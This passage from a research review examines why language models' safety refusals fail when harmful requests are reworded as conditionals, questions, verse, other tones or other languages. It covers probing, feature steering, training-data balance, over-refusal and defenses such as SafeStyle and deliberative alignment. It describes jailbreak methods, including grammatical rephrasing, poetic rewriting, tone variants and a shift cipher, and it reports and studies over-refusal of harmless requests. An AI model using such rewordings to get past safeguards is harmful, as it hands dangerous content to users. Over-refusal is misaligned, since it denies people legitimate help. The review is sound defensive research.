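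A probe with 70% accuracy is weak support for that conclusion. It used states averaged over the whole request, and each test set had only about 60 requests, so a moderate drop in accuracy could have gone unnoticed. Average accuracy could also have stayed stable even if the probe missed the particular requests that drew unsafe answers.

The model's own mistakes are better evidence. The table shows how Gemma 2 2B responded once to each of the 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless look-alikes. The last column gives the total for the two kinds of error.

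| Form | Unsafe answers to harmful requests | Refusals of harmless requests | Total errors out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| Statement | 2 | 30 | 32 |
| Conditional | 24 | 8 | 32 |
| Noun phrase | 21 | 13 | 34 |
| Question, present | 11 | 16 | 27 |
| Question, past | 17 | 17 | 34 |
| Question, future | 12 | 16 | 28 |
| Question, passive | 10 | 8 | 18 |

Gemma made only seven more errors with conditionals than with commands, so it could still separate harmful requests from harmless ones fairly well. It mainly refused less readily. This supports the view that recognition of harm mostly survives a change of grammar (a high h) while refusal weakens (a lower s).

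The table also shows that Gemma's own answers were right for 83% to 91% of the requests, so it must have been using information about harm that a probe with 70% accuracy does not capture.

One result in the paper suggests that grammar does affect the representation of harm to some extent. Klerings and colleagues tested two models with "circuit breakers", a form of training that disrupts a model's answer when its internal state resembles the states produced by harmful requests. Harmful commands reliably triggered the disruption, but the same requests in other grammatical forms mostly led to ordinary refusals. If all the forms had produced the same internal signal of harm, they should have triggered the disruption equally.

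### Strengthening the "imperative" feature

Klerings and colleagues next looked for the cause of the weaker refusals in Gemma 2 2B. They took conditional requests that the model had answered and calculated which sparse autoencoder features in its first five layers would most increase the refusal signal if strengthened. They then kept only those whose activity differed between commands and conditionals in unrelated text, including lines from the sitcom *The Big Bang Theory*. The most effective feature was labeled "imperative forms of verbs and expressions related to actions or commands".

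Gemma had given 97 unsafe answers across the seven forms other than commands. When the researchers strengthened the imperative feature, it refused all 97 requests. When they strengthened three randomly chosen features by the same amount, it refused an average of 18%. When they strengthened features related to instructions in two larger models, Qwen2.5 7B refused 97.2% of such requests and Llama 3.1 8B refused 98.2%.

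Strengthening the feature would not work as a fix, because it also made Gemma refuse 49% to 66% of the harmless look-alikes it had answered, depending on the form. Weakening the feature had a smaller effect. Of 100 harmful commands that Gemma had refused, it stopped refusing 23 and answered only 8 with harmful content.

Klerings and colleagues interpret this as a "soft AND-gate", in which a model refuses when a request is both harmful and in a familiar form. Their retraining experiment with more varied grammar supports their view that models learn this rule from training data made up mostly of commands. They also checked whether commands alone cause refusals, and found that three models refused at most 1% of everyday requests phrased as commands.

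Their conclusion goes further and describes syntax as "a necessary but not sufficient condition for refusal". The results do not support "necessary", because Gemma gave unsafe answers to only 2 of the 100 harmful statements and 24 of the 100 harmful conditionals. A weighted sum fits better:

the model refuses if a × (signal of harm) + b × (familiarity of form) > threshold

Under this rule, plainly dangerous requests pass the threshold in any form and everyday requests never do, so form matters only for the cases in between. Among those, as the table shows, the model answers some harmful requests when they are phrased as conditionals and refuses some harmless requests that resemble them when they are phrased as commands.

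The steering experiment also leaves doubt about what the feature represents. Klerings and colleagues chose it partly because they calculated that it would raise the refusal signal, but picked the comparison features at random. A fairer comparison would use features with an equally large predicted effect on refusal and no connection to grammar. They also set the feature to 1.5 times its maximum activity, which is stronger than a normal prompt would make it.

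Other features they tested suggest that it may represent more than grammar. One, labeled as representing phrases that begin with "how to", produced refusals for 95.9% of the 97 requests, although "how to" does not mark a command. These features may partly represent a request for instructions. That would make the models' reliance on them less arbitrary, because asking for instructions on a dangerous subject is usually riskier than commenting on it. Klerings and colleagues advise treating the automatic labels as rough guides.

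### What verse changes

Verse alters far more than grammar, so Sorokoletova and colleagues began their May 2026 study of Qwen3-14B by asking which part of it matters. Using 30 pairs of poems and prose requests, they edited one poetic device at a time, removing it from poems that had drawn unsafe answers and adding it to prose that had drawn safe ones. The devices included alliteration, unusual syntax, rhyme, meter, stanza form and imagery.

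On average, changing one device reversed the outcome in about 16% of cases. Removing rhyme, for instance, led to refusals of 5 of the 30 poems, and adding it led to unsafe answers to 7 of the 30 prose requests. But milder wording, rather than rhyme, caused those seven unsafe answers, because the researchers had replaced explicit harmful words to make the prose rhyme.

They therefore tested vocabulary separately. Moving the explicit terms from the prose into the poems was the only single change that consistently altered the outcomes. Swapping in moderately neutral words had no consistent effect.

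The 16% average is hard to interpret without a control. Some of the changes may come from rewording in general, since Zhou and colleagues also saw safe answers turn unsafe with no verse involved. A control using edits of similar size that left every poetic device in place would measure this effect.

Sorokoletova and colleagues conclude that poems succeed because irregularities accumulate and explicit words disappear. The evidence for the effect of vocabulary is stronger. To support accumulation, they give the example of a poem about a cyberattack that kept drawing a harmful answer after they had removed several metrical devices. The model refused only when almost nothing poetic remained. But the last version to succeed still contained metaphors, so the return of plain wording could explain the refusal by itself.

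### What attention can and cannot show

Sorokoletova and colleagues also looked inside the model, but they measured attention instead of states. As a model writes each new token, its attention mechanism gives every earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The researchers recorded the weights on the prompt during the first 50 tokens of each answer, for all the AILuminate prompts and their verse versions. They reduced each record to 72 averages, one for each combination of three stretches of the answer, four groups of layers and six kinds of prompt token, such as figurative language, harmful content and punctuation.

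They then trained probes on these averages.

| What the probe had to predict | Accuracy | Accuracy from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the prompt was verse or prose | 98.5% | 50% |
| Whether the answer to a prose prompt was unsafe | 67.3% | 50% |
| Whether the answer to a poem was unsafe | 65.8% | 53% |

The results suggest that the model recognizes verse easily but processes style largely separately from how it detects harmful content. More complex classifiers predicted safety no better than the simple probe, so the probe's simplicity does not explain the weak result.

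The 98.5% figure is less impressive than it looks, because verse and prose differ so obviously that a short program counting words and line breaks might do as well. The poems were much longer, and since attention weights add up to 1, each token in a longer prompt tends to receive less attention. Attention to punctuation was also one of the strongest clues.

The safety figures measure only how well the probes predicted the model's response, not whether the model recognized harm, because every prompt in the study was harmful and the probes had no harmless poems for comparison. The 72 averages also seem to lose much of the information that would help predict the response. A refusal is usually obvious within the first 50 tokens of an answer, so by then the model's internal activity must contain far more information about the outcome than these probes recovered.

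Researchers also disagree about whether attention explains a model's behavior. As Sorokoletova and colleagues note, Jain and Wallace showed in 2019 that very different attention patterns can lead to the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year that attention helps explain predictions if one considers only realistic alternative patterns.

Refusals may also arise elsewhere in the model. Sorokoletova and colleagues suggest that safety-relevant computation involves the MLPs, which they did not examine. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) traces a safety pathway from attention to the MLPs. It measures how well the output of each separates harmful from harmless prompts, and how strongly each pushes the model toward a refusal. If recognizing harmful prompts depends more on attention and refusing them depends more on the MLPs, as the title suggests, attention patterns would be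 a poor place to look for the decision to refuse.

### Whether verse hides the harm

The two studies point to different failures. Rewriting a command as a conditional keeps its explicit words, and Gemma could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones fairly well. Verse often replaces those words, and putting them back made Qwen3-14B refuse more. A change of grammar therefore plausibly lowers mostly s, while verse lowers h as well.

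| | Grammar (Klerings and colleagues) | Verse (Sorokoletova and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit harmful words | Kept | Often replaced |
| What the probe examined | States while the model read the request | Attention while it wrote the answer |
| What the probe predicted | Harmful or harmless request | Safe or unsafe answer |
| Probe accuracy | About 70% | About 66% |
| Change that restored refusals | Strengthening one feature | Restoring explicit words |

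The probe accuracies are similar, but only the 70% figure concerns recognition of harm, so neither study shows directly that h falls in verse. Bisconti and colleagues suggested an explanation of that kind in their original poetry study, namely that safety mechanisms depend more on features of ordinary prose than on a representation of harmful intent, but they left the internal causes to future work.

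In an example from Joad and colleagues, Gemma 2 9B refused, on safety grounds, a request about removing evidence from a crime scene. When the researchers took out the words that indicated a crime, it replied with a clarifying question, which was reasonable because the request was now vague. But when a harmful poem succeeds, the model interprets the request well enough to give an unsafe answer. If h falls in verse, the model must therefore interpret the request correctly without classing it as dangerous.

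Joad and colleagues also write that a request the model recognizes as harmful "continues to elicit a safety refusal however the request is phrased". This seems to count against the idea that models recognize harm and then fail to refuse. If this were generally true, s would stay close to 1 in every style, and almost every failure would be a failure to recognize harm.

But they offered the remark as a plausible reason for an unexpected result and did not test it. They were trying to change the reasons Gemma 2 9B gave for refusing. They rewrote the prompts used to compute the refusal direction, pushed the model along the new direction, and counted the reasons in its answers to 50 harmful requests. One rewrite raised the number of refusals that cited the model's own limitations from 6 to 26. Two others, meant to make it cite an unclear request or an unsupported medium, had no measurable effect.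 The strong push made the model refuse almost everything, and the 50 requests kept their original wording, so the experiment could not show whether refusals survive a change of style.

The more direct evidence, however, shows that s can be well below 1, even if recognizing harm makes a refusal much more likely. The 62 prompts in *SafeDepth* produced both a danger signal and a harmful answer. Reblitz-Richardson found that gpt-oss-20b, a model that reasons before it answers, can register harm and still reason its way out of refusing.

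To test whether a model still recognizes harm in verse, researchers could train a harm probe on plain requests and apply it to harmful poems and matched harmless ones. If the probe classified most of the harmful poems that the model answered as harmful, and most of the matched poems as harmless, this would suggest that the model recognizes the harm but fails at a later step. If the probe couldn't tell them apart, the result would be ambiguous, because probes often fail on unfamiliar text even when the model represents the information in another form.

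*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* ran into this difficulty with encoded prompts. Its probe results would have held for 14 encodings under a standard statistical test, but they held for only two under a stricter comparison with text that no model could decode. The paper withdrew its attempt to determine whether the harm signal had failed or the models had failed to use it, and reported only how the models behaved.

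Steering could provide a second test without a harm probe. Sorokoletova and colleagues propose looking for a direction that represents verse and weakening it while the model reads a harmful poem. If the model began refusing again, even though the words had not changed, the poetic form itself would be part of the reason it had complied. Otherwise, the lack of explicit words would be the more likely explanation.

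All of this evidence comes from open models that are small by current standards. The steering experiments on grammar used models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, and the verse study used one 14-billion-parameter model with its reasoning mode turned off. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google can run the same tests on the models behind Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini. Those models might fail for different reasons, especially when they reason at length before answering.

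## What safety training on varied wording achieves

If refusals fail because safety training covers too few kinds of wording, the obvious remedy is to add more kinds. Developers can do this with little effort by rewording or translating harmful requests they already have. A model trained this way might learn to refuse harmful requests in any wording, so that a few added styles protect against many. It might instead learn to refuse only in the styles it saw, and developers would then have to anticipate every style a user could try. Extra refusal examples may improve safety, but they can also make a model decline ordinary users' harmless requests.

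### What the training data contain

Klerings and colleagues examined the post-training data of three open model families, Olmo 3, Apertus and Tulu 3. They used a language-analysis program to label the last sentence of each English prompt as a command or a question.

| Model family | Training stage | Share of commands |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | 87% |
| Olmo 3 | Preference optimization (DPO) | 81% |
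| Olmo 3 | Reinforcement learning | 84% |
| Apertus | SFT | 59% |
| Apertus | Preference optimization (a variant called QRPO) | 81% |
| Tulu 3 | SFT | 73% |
| Tulu 3 | DPO | 82% |
| Tulu 3 | Reinforcement learning | 60% |

Between 96% and 97% of the sentences were in the active voice. The analysis did not count conditionals, although these drew the most unsafe answers from all 16 models in the study.

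These shares cover all the prompts, most of which have nothing to do with safety. The safety prompts for Olmo 3 and Tulu 3 were more evenly split between commands and questions. This counts against the simplest explanation, that models refuse commands most reliably because nearly all the refusals in their training data followed commands. Klerings and colleagues argue that the commands in the rest of the data outweigh the more balanced safety prompts. But most of those other commands presumably came with helpful answers, which should make a model less likely to refuse commands.

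### Retraining a model on varied grammar

Interest in grammar goes back to 2024, when Maksym Andriushchenko and Nicolas Flammarion found that several models answered harmful requests far more often when the requests were phrased as questions about the past. Klerings and colleagues point out that this rewording both turned a command into a question and moved it into the past tense. When they tested the two changes separately, each raised the attack success rate (ASR).

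To find out whether training data causes the weakness, they fine-tuned three versions of the Llama 3.1 8B base model, which had not yet gone through post-training, on a tenth of Tulu 3's SFT data. One version got no safety examples, another got harmful requests phrased only as commands, and the third got harmful requests in varied grammatical forms. Safety examples made up 1% of the data for the last two versions, reduced from about 10% in the original mix to limit over-refusal.

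The table shows the share of 100 harmful requests that drew at least one unsafe answer in ten tries.

| Form of the test request | No safety examples | Commands only | Varied forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command | 38% | 0% | 23% |
| Statement | 27% | 5% | 7% |
| Conditional | 90% | 85% | 8% |
| Noun phrase | 68% | 56% | 10% |
| Question, present | 69% | 38% | 10% |
| Question, past | 86% | 58% | 10% |
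| Question, future | 76% | 40% | 11% |
| Question, passive | 76% | 49% | 13% |
| Average | 66% | 41% | 12% |

Training on harmful requests phrased as commands eliminated unsafe answers to commands, but only reduced the rate of unsafe answers to conditionals from 90% to 85%. Training on varied phrasings reduced the rate for conditionals to 8%, and hardly reduced general ability. The model trained on varied phrasings scored 0.9 points lower on MMLU than the one trained only on commands, and slightly higher on tests of instruction following, common sense and mathematics.

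The varied version did worse on commands, where the rate rose from 0% to 23%. With 100 requests, chance cannot explain a rise that large. According to the paper's introduction, varied training cut the worst-case rate from 85% to 8%, but those figures are for conditionals. Commands had the highest rate after varied training, so the worst-case rate fell only to 23%.

Klerings and colleagues offer two reasons for the rise. The rest of the training data still consisted mostly of commands with helpful answers, and fewer of the safety examples were now commands. If the team spread the safety examples evenly over eight forms, only about one training example in 800 was a refused command. Adding new forms while keeping all the original commands might avoid the problem, but the team did not try this. They suggest the effect may also weaken with more training data.

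The version trained without safety examples gave unsafe answers to 90% of conditionals and 38% of commands, so the safety examples did not create the gap between the two forms. Stray refusals elsewhere in the data may have caused it, or the model may have given less harmful answers to blunt commands for some other reason. Training on refused commands widened the gap from 52 percentage points to 85.

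The team did not report how often the retrained models refused harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Part of the improvement could therefore come from the models refusing more requests of every kind. The tests of general ability might not reveal this, because they contain few requests that sound dangerous.

Klerings and colleagues show that changing only the grammar of the safety examples changes which forms of request a model refuses. This supports their view that the weakness comes from the data. They do not present such changes as a fix, because every dataset is unbalanced in some way. A developer who balances commands and questions may still have safety examples that are all short, or all in modern English, and the model could come to rely on those features instead.

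The experiment also leaves open the central question of whether the trained model would refuse a harmful request in a new form. The training and test requests came in the same forms, and Llama 3.3 70B reworded both sets, so the results show only that the trained model learned the forms it practiced.

### How harmless examples weaken refusals

Harmless training data can also change what a model refuses. In *When Style Breaks Safety*, Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) studied the effects of adapting a safety-trained model to a particular style of writing. By "style" they mean the answer format a user asks for, such as a list, a poem or a legal document. The requests themselves were in ordinary prose, unlike those in the poetry study.

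The team first took 2,134 harmful requests from seven safety benchmarks and removed the words that asked for a format. Of 36 models, 32 gave unsafe answers more often to the full requests than to the phrases that remained. The comparison is not quite fair, because a bare phrase gives a model less to act on than a complete request.

A smaller test added six formats to the same 50 harmful phrases. Asking for an answer in Shakespearean English raised the attack success rate by 28.7 points on average, compared with 10.2 for a poem and 1.5 for a list. Any unfairness in using bare phrases applies equally to all six formats, so it cannot explain these differences.

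The team then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 1,000 harmless instructions, either all asking for lists or all asking for poems, after filtering out any answers that touched on safety. Refusals generally became less reliable, and the attack success rate (ASR) rose most when a harmful request asked for the format used in fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on a mixture of formats weakened safety the least overall.

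After training on lists, the model gave more unsafe answers to harmful requests for lists, even when they were worded differently from the training instructions. The increase was much smaller for harmful requests that shared only the opening word "create" with those instructions. The model seems to have learned to answer requests for lists helpfully, not just to respond to a few words.

The team's remedy, SafeStyle, adds 50 refusals of harmful requests in the same format as the harmless training data. The table shows how the ASR of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct changed after fine-tuning on 10,000 harmless instructions in one format. The test requests asked for that format.

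| Format | No safety examples | Safety examples in their original wording | Safety examples in the matching format |
|---|---|---|---|
| List | +28.0 points | −3.2 | −3.6 |
| Poem | +39.4 | +16.6 | −1.5 |
| News story | +34.2 | +4.5 | −8.2 |
| Legal document | +56.7 | +9.6 | −8.6 |
| Shakespearean English | +13.2 | −6.9 | −34.0 |
| Code | +36.0 | −1.7 | −8.4 |

When the model was fine-tuned on lists, Shakespearean English or code, adding safety examples in their original wording kept it at least as safe as before. With poems and legal documents, it still became clearly less safe. Only safety examples written in the same format as the fine-tuning data kept the attack success rate (ASR) at or below its starting level in all six formats. On Gemma 3 12B, fine-tuning on poems raised the ASR by 28.2 points without safety examples and by 19.4 points with examples in their original wording, but did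 not raise it when the safety examples were also written as poems.

The matching refusals did little harm to the answers. Fine-tuning on poems improved Llama's score for harmless poem requests by 16.8 points without safety examples and by 16.6 with matching ones. For legal documents, the improvement fell from 19.7 to 16.4 points. These tests would detect a model that had begun to refuse poem requests in general, but not one that refused harmless requests only when they touched on sensitive subjects, because Xiao and colleagues did not use benign twins.

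### Languages left out of training

The best evidence that refusals carry over to new kinds of wording comes from MSafeTemp, the multilingual dataset released with *How I Aligned Your Model* in October 2026. Its training set expands 2,000 harmful requests from the WildGuard collection into 44 languages and includes matching harmless requests.

For the Apertus models, refusals of harmful requests made up 10.5% of the SFT data by weight. Helpful answers to harmless requests, many worded similarly to the harmful ones, made up 16%, and ordinary instructions made up the rest. The researchers then applied DPO to pairs of answers that mostly came from the fine-tuned model.

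The evaluation used HarmBench requests in 59 languages other than English, 16 of which were absent from the safety training. The table gives the models' average attack success rate (ASR) before training and after both stages.

| Model | 43 trained languages | Relative fall | 16 held-out languages | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.2% → 1.1% | 89% | 11.0% → 2.3% | 79% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 24.3% → 2.8% | 88% | 15.1% → 3.3% | 78% |
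| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.0% → 2.0% | 88% | 16.0% → 2.1% | 87% |

After training, each of the three models' results on the held-out languages were within 1.2 points of its results on the trained ones. Memorizing the training requests cannot explain this, because the test requests came from a different collection.

Similarity between languages explains only part of the transfer. The training data included Croatian and Serbian, which are very close to Bosnian, but Basque, Georgian, Welsh and Irish have no close relatives in it. Apertus's rate in those four languages still fell from 9–14% to 1.3–1.8%.

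Zulu and Hausa were the main exceptions. Apertus's ASR fell only from 12.4% to 9.7% in Zulu and from 11.1% to 6.9% in Hausa, while its average in the other 14 held-out languages was 1.4%. The training data included Swahili, a relative of Zulu, so training on a related language is not always enough. A model may also need to know the new language well enough to recognize harmful requests in it.

Training on a language did not always lower ASR in that language either. Olmo's ASR in Amharic, a training language, rose from 5.8% to 23.1%. Olmo may have handled Amharic so poorly at first that few of its answers were useful enough to count as unsafe, and the helpful examples in the training data may then have taught it to answer more clearly. The Amharic figures may also be unreliable, because per-language figures can rest on few usable answers.

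The evidence for this transfer is also limited because the training and test requests probably share habits of phrasing. The researchers produced both in the same way and with the same translation model. The models learned to refuse new harmful requests in new languages, but the study did not test whether they would also refuse them in a new literary form.

### A general rule or more covered styles

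The results suggest that training on varied languages can teach a fairly general rule, but that training on varied grammar and formats helps mostly with the forms it covers. Results for monitoring systems are also mixed. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) found that more diverse training data helped guard models, which label conversations as safe or unsafe, detect some unfamiliar kinds of failure but not most.

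The SafeStyle results conflict less with the language results than they appear to, because the protection from safety examples in their original wording partly carried over to other formats. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, these examples prevented 58% of the rise in attack success rate for poems, 83% for legal documents and 87% for news stories. Preventing the rest required safety examples in the matching format.

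Along with those 50 safety examples, the model also trained on 10,000 harmless examples that taught it to write poems or legal documents on request. The language experiment had no comparable set of harmless examples in Basque or Welsh. SafeStyle therefore shows how well refusals survive when other training in a given format encourages the model to comply, and is weaker evidence of how far refusals spread without that opposing training. The rise in unsafe answers to commands in the grammar experiment fits this explanation, because the rest of that training data contained many commands with helpful answers.

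Xiao and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on only one of six formats and measured the average ASR across all six. They report that SafeStyle lowers the ASR even for styles absent from training. When the training format was legal documents, the average fell by 1.5 points with safety examples that matched that format and by 0.9 points with safety examples in their original wording.

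But that average includes legal documents, where the ASR fell by 8.6 points with matching examples and rose by 9.6 with examples in their original wording. If all these figures come from the same training runs, the average for the other five formats fell by only about 0.1 points with matching examples, compared with about 3 points with the original wording. News stories show the same pattern. Matching examples seem to protect against attacks in the format they match, while more varied examples may help slightly more with other formats.

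Safety training probably also transfers less well to verse than to a new language. A translated request still names the dangerous thing openly. If a model represents the translation much as it represents the English original, a refusal it learned in one language can apply in the other. Verse often replaces the explicit words, which may make the harm harder to recognize. Even a model that has learned a general rule about refusing harm could therefore fail to apply it to a metaphorical poem.

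None of these studies trains a model to refuse harmful requests in some literary styles and then tests it on others. An experiment could train one version of a model to refuse harmful requests in plain prose and another to refuse the same number in verse, legal prose and dialect. It could then test both versions on harmful requests in archaic prose and stream-of-consciousness writing, along with matching harmless requests in each style. If the version trained on several styles refused many more of the harmful requests but no more of the harmless ones, it would have learned something more general than the styles in its training data.

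A test that needs fewer resources would repeat the grammar experiment eight times, each time leaving a different form out of the safety examples. Leaving out conditionals would be most informative, because refusals learned from commands carried over to them poorly.

### Over-refusal and other costs

*How I Aligned Your Model* measured the side effects of varied safety training more fully than the other studies did. The table shows results before the extra training, after SFT, and after DPO. The ASR and over-refusal figures are averages across languages on HarmBench requests and their benign twins. GSM8K tests school mathematics.

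| Model | ASR | Over-refusal | GSM8K score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 21.5% → 4.3% → 2.9% | 2.7% → 28.4% → 19.8% | 83.0 → 75.6 → 76.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9% → 1.7% → 2.0% | 4.5% → 14.1% → 5.3% | 84.0 → 67.9 → 68.5 |
| Apertus 8B | 10.3% → 3.0% → 1.4% | 10.3% → 13.4% → 6.3% | 63.3 → 50.3 → 51.4 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 2.3% → 3.0% → 1.3% | 23.2% → 13.5% → 6.0% | 80.2 → 72.8 → 72.4 |

Over-refusal increased most in Olmo, and the increase was in languages other than English. In English, Olmo refused about 10% of the benign twins at every stage. After both stages of training, its over-refusal had risen from 0.3% to 45.1% in Swahili and from 0.4% to 43.6% in Estonian. Before that training, Olmo answered too much in Swahili, giving unsafe answers to 20.3% of the harmful requests, so its low starting rate there was not evidence that it could tell benign requests from harmful ones.

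These figures may overstate the problem. Human reviewers judged some of the supposedly harmless requests to be harmful. In a separate check on Apertus 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, most of the over-refusal that appeared after SFT was partial or hedged answers, not outright refusals.

DPO reduced over-refusal in all four models. For Apertus 8B, about 91% of the 58,272 training pairs taught the model to prefer a helpful answer over a refusal when the request was harmless, and the other 9% taught it to prefer a refusal over an answer when the request was harmful. Both Apertus models finished with fewer unsafe answers and less over-refusal than they started with, so safety can improve without increasing over-refusal.

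Llama's over-refusal depended on which harmless requests it was tested on. On the benign twins, it rose only slightly, from 4.5% to 5.3%. On OR-Bench, a separate English test of over-refusal, it rose from 4.6% to 24.8%. About a fifth of the prompts in OR-Bench may be harmful, so some of those refusals may be right. But the difference between the two tests suggests that harmless training examples, like training examples of refusals, work best on requests similar to them.

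All four models also became worse at mathematics, by 7 to 16 points. The researchers suspect that the ordinary instruction data in the mix caused this, and some of their other results support that explanation. When they trained five base models on the safety data alone, GSM8K scores rose for three and fell for two, by less than a point for Apertus 1.5 and by 5.2 points for Apertus 8B. But base models have had no instruction training, so they may have less mathematical skill to lose.

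### How harmless phrases become refusal triggers

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, offer an explanation for over-refusal. Most harmful requests also contain harmless material. Someone who wants help faking a customer testimonial might begin with "Can you help me" and mention making a video. If the training data pairs this request with a refusal, the model can learn to associate the harmless phrases with refusing too. The paper calls these phrases refusal triggers.

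A simple ratio shows how this can happen:

share of refusals for a phrase = refused examples that contain it ÷ all examples that contain it

If ten harmful requests in the training data mention a filing cabinet and no harmless ones do, "filing cabinet" predicts a refusal as reliably as the harmful words do. Adding thousands of harmless examples about other subjects doesn't change this. After adding ten harmless requests about filing cabinets, only half of the requests that mention one are harmful, so the model has to rely on the words that make a request harmful. A real model doesn't count exact phrases like this, but it does learn similar associations.

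The same reasoning applies in reverse to SafeStyle. When a model is fine-tuned on 10,000 harmless requests for poems, none of the examples are refusals, and nothing in that training discourages the model from answering harmful requests. Adding fifty refusals of harmful poem requests raises the share of refusals to only about 0.5%, but the model can now reduce its training loss by learning to tell harmful poem requests from harmless ones.

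To test whether triggers cause refusals, Xue and colleagues had GPT-4o remove the harmful content from the requests in a safety dataset while keeping the rest. They gave these harmless versions to a Llama 3 8B model that an outside developer had modified to refuse very little. The model refused 3.6% of them before safety training and 100% after training on refusals alone. When the training also included harmless examples, it still refused 71.4%. That figure fell to 45.4% for looser rewordings that dropped several details of the original requests.

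The model's internal states also fit this explanation. In a Llama 2 chat model trained only on refusals, the states were closer to those produced by the triggers when the model refused an ordinary chat request than when it answered one. This correlation does not prove that the triggers caused those refusals.

The remedy is to use the triggers as harmless training examples, each paired with a helpful answer. The team compared 248 of these matched examples with about 22,000 general instructions from the public Alpaca dataset. The table shows the results for the modified Llama 3 model.

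| Test | Before safety training | With general harmless examples | With matched harmless examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat requests refused | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| Harmless look-alikes refused | 10.0% | 96.0% | 56.0% |
| School mathematics problems refused | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Database tasks refused | 0.8% | 99.1% | 5.4% |
| Difficult OR-Bench requests refused | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
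| Harmful SORRY-Bench requests answered | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |

The matched examples worked much better than a general set almost 90 times as large, but the model still refused more than half of the harmless look-alikes. The paper states that its method brings refusals of harmless requests below their starting level, but in this experiment refusals stayed above that level on all five tests.

The team counted refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot". This method is probably more reliable for older models like these than for recent ones, but it counts any answer to a harmful request without such a phrase as unsafe, even a useless one.

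When the team loosened the match slightly, by building the harmless examples from rewordings that could each drop one detail of the original trigger, refusals of ordinary chat requests rose from 21.1% to 54.6%. Unsafe answers on SORRY-Bench fell from 8.0% to 3.5%. For a developer who adds refused sonnets to the training data, this suggests that a general collection of harmless poetry would help less than harmless sonnets with much the same subjects and phrasing as the refused ones.

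Matched examples reduced safety more with reinforcement learning. With general harmless examples, the modified Llama 3 model answered 8.2% of the harmful SORRY-Bench requests and refused 67% of the harmless look-alikes. Matched examples cut those refusals to 18% but raised the share of harmful requests answered to 25.3%.

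## Other ways to make refusals depend on meaning

Training on more varied requests requires developers to guess which styles users will try next. They can instead restate each request in plain prose, teach the model the reasons behind its rules, change the refusals in the training data, or check the model's answers with a separate classifier. Each could in principle work for a style nobody anticipated, but few studies have compared the same requests in plain and unusual wording.

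### Restating the request in neutral prose

A developer can have a second language model rewrite each request in neutral prose before the main model sees it. Panda and Rai (2025) tested this in *Say It Differently*, on tone rather than verse or dialect. They took 512 harmful requests from three public collections and had GPT-4.1 rewrite each in 11 tones: angry, curious, desperate, fearful, flattering, kind, passive-aggressive, polite, sad, scolding and threatening. They sent the requests to 16 models, including Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o mini and Grok 4. They then had GPT-4.1 put the rewritten requests into neutral prose and sent the models those versions too.

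The table shows the attack success rate (ASR), averaged over the 16 models.

| Collection | Original requests | Rewritten in 11 tones | After neutralizing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiJail | 5% | 29% | 8% |
| HarmBench | 10% | 36% | 11% |
| JailbreakHub | 32% | 49% | 6% |

The largest rise was for Llama 3.2 3B on HarmBench, from 7.0% to 64.5%.

The middle column overstates the effect of tone. On HarmBench, no single tone drew unsafe answers to more than 13.8% of requests on average, and only the curious, fearful and kind tones beat the original wording. The passive-aggressive tone drew unsafe answers to 2.3%. The much higher rates in the table make sense only if a request counted as a success when any of its 11 versions drew an unsafe answer. An attacker would gain a lot by trying all 11 tones, but nothing on average by picking one at random. The rates for single tones may also include cruder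 rewritings that Panda and Rai made from fixed templates.

On MultiJail and HarmBench, neutralizing brought the rates back down close to those for the original requests. Part of that fall may come from fewer tries, if the last column counts only one neutral version of each request. All 16 models ended well below their original rates on JailbreakHub, which collects jailbreak prompts that people shared online, so GPT-4.1 probably removed the jailbreak along with the tone. A developer would welcome this, but it weakens Panda and Rai's argument that the fall measures the effect of style alone.

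Neutralizing also removes information that the main model needs to answer some requests. If someone pastes in a sonnet and asks about its meter, the model would receive a prose summary with no meter to discuss. A frightened or desperate user may need an answer that takes the fear into account, but the summary might leave it out. All the test requests were harmful, so the study does not show how much neutralizing would worsen ordinary answers.

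A developer could avoid most of this damage by using the neutral version only to decide whether to refuse, and then letting the model answer the original. The rewriting model would still have to understand the request. A change of tone can leave the dangerous words in place, but a metaphor replaces them. If the rewriting model took the metaphor literally, its neutral version of a harmful poem would be harmless.

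### Teaching the model to reason about its rules

A reasoning model can restate a request for itself and still see the original. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a training method that encourages this, which the company used for o1 and its other early reasoning models. The training has four steps:

1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. It gives the model safety-related requests together with the relevant parts of its written policy, and collects answers whose reasoning refers to that policy.
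3. It removes the policy text from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on these examples, so that the model learns to recall the rules unaided.
4. It uses reinforcement learning to reward good answers, as judged by a scoring model that can see the policy.

Ordinary safety training gives a model examples of requests to refuse, from which it must infer the rule. Here the model learns the rule itself, in words that apply to any style. In the earlier formula r = h × s, restating a strange request in plain words should raise h, the chance that the model recognizes the harm. Checking the request against the policy should raise s, the chance that the model refuses once it has recognized the harm.

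OpenAI illustrates this with a request enciphered by the 13-place shift. o1 decoded the message in its reasoning, identified the user's attempt to get around the policy, and refused. One example can't show how often this works, and the 13-place shift is the easiest shift cipher for models to decode. OpenAI also reports that the training generalized strongly to unfamiliar safety problems. In its tests, o1 balanced refusing jailbreaks and answering harmless questions better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro did.

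OpenAI's system card for o1, which reports the model's safety tests, describes substantial improvements on the company's hardest jailbreak tests and lists a separate multilingual evaluation. An overall jailbreak score combines many techniques, so it does not show how a model handles verse or archaic prose. To show that, a system card would need to give refusal rates for the same requests in plain and restyled form, and for matching harmless requests.

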